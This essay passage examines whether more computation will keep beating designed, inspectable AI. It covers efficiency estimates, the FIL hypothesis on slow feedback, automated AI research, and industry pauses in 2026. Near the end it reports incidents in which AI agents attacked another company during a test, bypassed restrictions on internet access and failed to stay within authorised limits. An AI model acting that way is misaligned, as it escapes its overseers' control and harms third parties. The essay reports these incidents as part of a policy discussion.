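Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried in 2025 to find where these savings had come from. Earlier work implied that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team removed recent improvements one at a time from small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, so the total was below 100. A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years means that the computation needed halved about every 9 months, compared with about every 20 months for a 100-fold gain.

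Most of the difference came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Gundlach's team found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from a small saving in small models to an enormous one in large models. Counting such effects, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely partly because they depend on the size of the model.

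The transformer fits Sutton's lesson well, because its advantage lay in what it could do with more computation. Better ideas and more computation are therefore not independent sources of progress. If computation stopped growing, researchers would lose part of the benefit of their best ideas. A readable network's disadvantage in a small experiment also may not predict its disadvantage at full size, which could be larger or smaller.

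### When the answer takes a week

In board games and mathematics, a program quickly gets feedback on whether it was right. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue that the bitter lesson has implicitly depended on this fast feedback. They call the time between a system's prediction and the feedback on it the feedback information loop, or FIL. They argue that as the FIL lengthens, methods that learn purely from data will hit a fundamental limit, and human knowledge will become valuable again.

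Their estimates of the total waiting time depend on how many verdicts a system needs. They take a million as typical of past successes and a thousand as an optimistic figure for a more efficient learner.

| Time for one verdict | A thousand verdicts | A million verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| One minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| One hour | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| One day | 2.7 years | About 2,700 years |

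Synthesising a chemical takes from about an hour to several weeks, so a system that learned chemistry by trial and error alone might wait for centuries. The table assumes, however, that each test starts only when the last one has finished. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would get through a million one-hour tests in 42 days. Rozanov and colleagues allow for this in a formula. With *k* tests running at once, a total time *B* and a wait of *τ* for each verdict, a system gets *M* = *kB*/*τ* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

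1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

Suppose a chemist can test one candidate a day for 30 days. If one candidate in a thousand works, the chance of finding one is about 3 per cent. If knowledge of chemistry rules out enough bad candidates to make it one in twenty, the chance rises to 79 per cent. If each test took a minute, the chemist could run 43,200 tests and would almost certainly succeed without that knowledge.

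The team tested the idea on 100 problems in writing code for graphics processors, where testing each attempt takes minutes. They broke the task into the stages a human engineer would follow (make the code compile, then run, then give correct answers) and told a language model how to deal with a failure at each stage. With this advice, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 33 per cent of the problems correctly, up from 21 per cent. A general model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved from 2 to 12 per cent. The advice did little to make the code faster, which was the final goal.

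A further result weakens the case that the bitter lesson is ending. A version of the same Qwen model with more training on code solved 22 per cent of the problems without the advice and 23 per cent with it. Rozanov and colleagues take this as support for their view that built-in knowledge matters when data are scarce. But it also fits the pattern Sutton described, because the extra training helped more than the human knowledge did and left that knowledge of almost no use. The extra training relied on code that already existed, so their argument is much stronger in fields that have no such stock of data.

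Even there, it favours built-in knowledge, but not necessarily transparency. The built-in knowledge in this experiment was a set of written instructions to an opaque model. People could read the instructions but could not see how the model used them.

### What a slowdown would give designers

If computation stopped getting cheaper and budgets stopped growing, hand-designed systems would no longer have to catch up with competitors that keep improving as computation grows. MIRI spent about four years on its alternative to gradient descent, and a project of that kind might need twenty. Researchers who could no longer improve their results with a larger computer would also have more reason to look for structure that reduces the data a system needs, as convolution did for vision networks trained on few images.

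But a slowdown in the growth of computation would not make any designed system better. Existing opaque models would remain, along with the computers that run them. A readable network that needs eight times as much computation as its rivals would still have that disadvantage. Hand-written knowledge would gain least, since Cyc's staff were slow for reasons unrelated to the price of chips.

Designers may not get the extra time, because AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimates that its model led 26 per cent of the work of building its next models in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), says it has built an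 automated research intern and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Faster research would not necessarily favour opaque systems. Suppose AGI by current methods is ten years away and an inspectable version is fifteen years away. If AI tripled the speed of both projects, the first would take a little over three years and the second would take five, so the gap between them would shrink from five years to less than two. But governments would also have only about three years, rather than ten, to agree to wait for the inspectable version, and nothing suggests that AI would speed up their negotiations as much as the research.

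AI researchers will probably not speed up both projects equally, either. A program can measure a model's error or test score thousands of times a day, but judging whether people understand the model still requires people. Slow feedback would hold back both kinds of work to some extent. Rozanov and colleagues estimate that one experiment in automated research on large language models takes from under a day to several months.

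### Agreeing to use the weaker method

The fourth premise, the prediction that the most capable method will be built first, is about rivalry. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company with such a rule is unlikely to choose a weaker method for the sake of transparency unless its rivals do the same.

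Sutton believes that people will not coordinate. He told Patel that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us, because no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view and there is no consensus about how the world should be run. He thinks people should be proud of this succession. But countries have limited particular technologies without agreeing about much else. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led countries to end most production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It helped that manufacturers could develop affordable substitutes. For AI, the substitute would be an inspectable system, so people who want an agreement have a reason to want such a system even if it works less well.

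Since 2023, MIRI has mainly argued for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand the subject far better. Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. It turned to this plan because it had lost hope of a technical solution in time, and because the public and officials took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. It thinks the plan is very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other.

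The laboratories slowed down briefly in 2026, mostly after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause of most work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked this pause to an agent that had bypassed a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

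Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence against the race premise than a two-week delay, because OpenAI held back a new model while its competitors were releasing theirs. But the company continued to offer another opaque model.

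Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

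Governments mostly declined to impose limits. The Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) described the American president's position on 29 September, the day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but is not enforceable in court. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of the same month listed no bill on the most advanced systems, and the European Union had already postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and later. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but did not agree to halt any AI work.

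The laboratories added safeguards around their existing methods, and the accord deals with how companies supervise those methods. None of these steps replaced trained networks with a system that people had designed to be understood. Even MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, think people should use a halt to find ways to make humans more intelligent, and leave alignment to those more intelligent humans, rather than start building a readable AI straight away. In 2026 nobody could offer an inspectable system that was only slightly weaker than the capable opaque ones, so no company had to choose between them.
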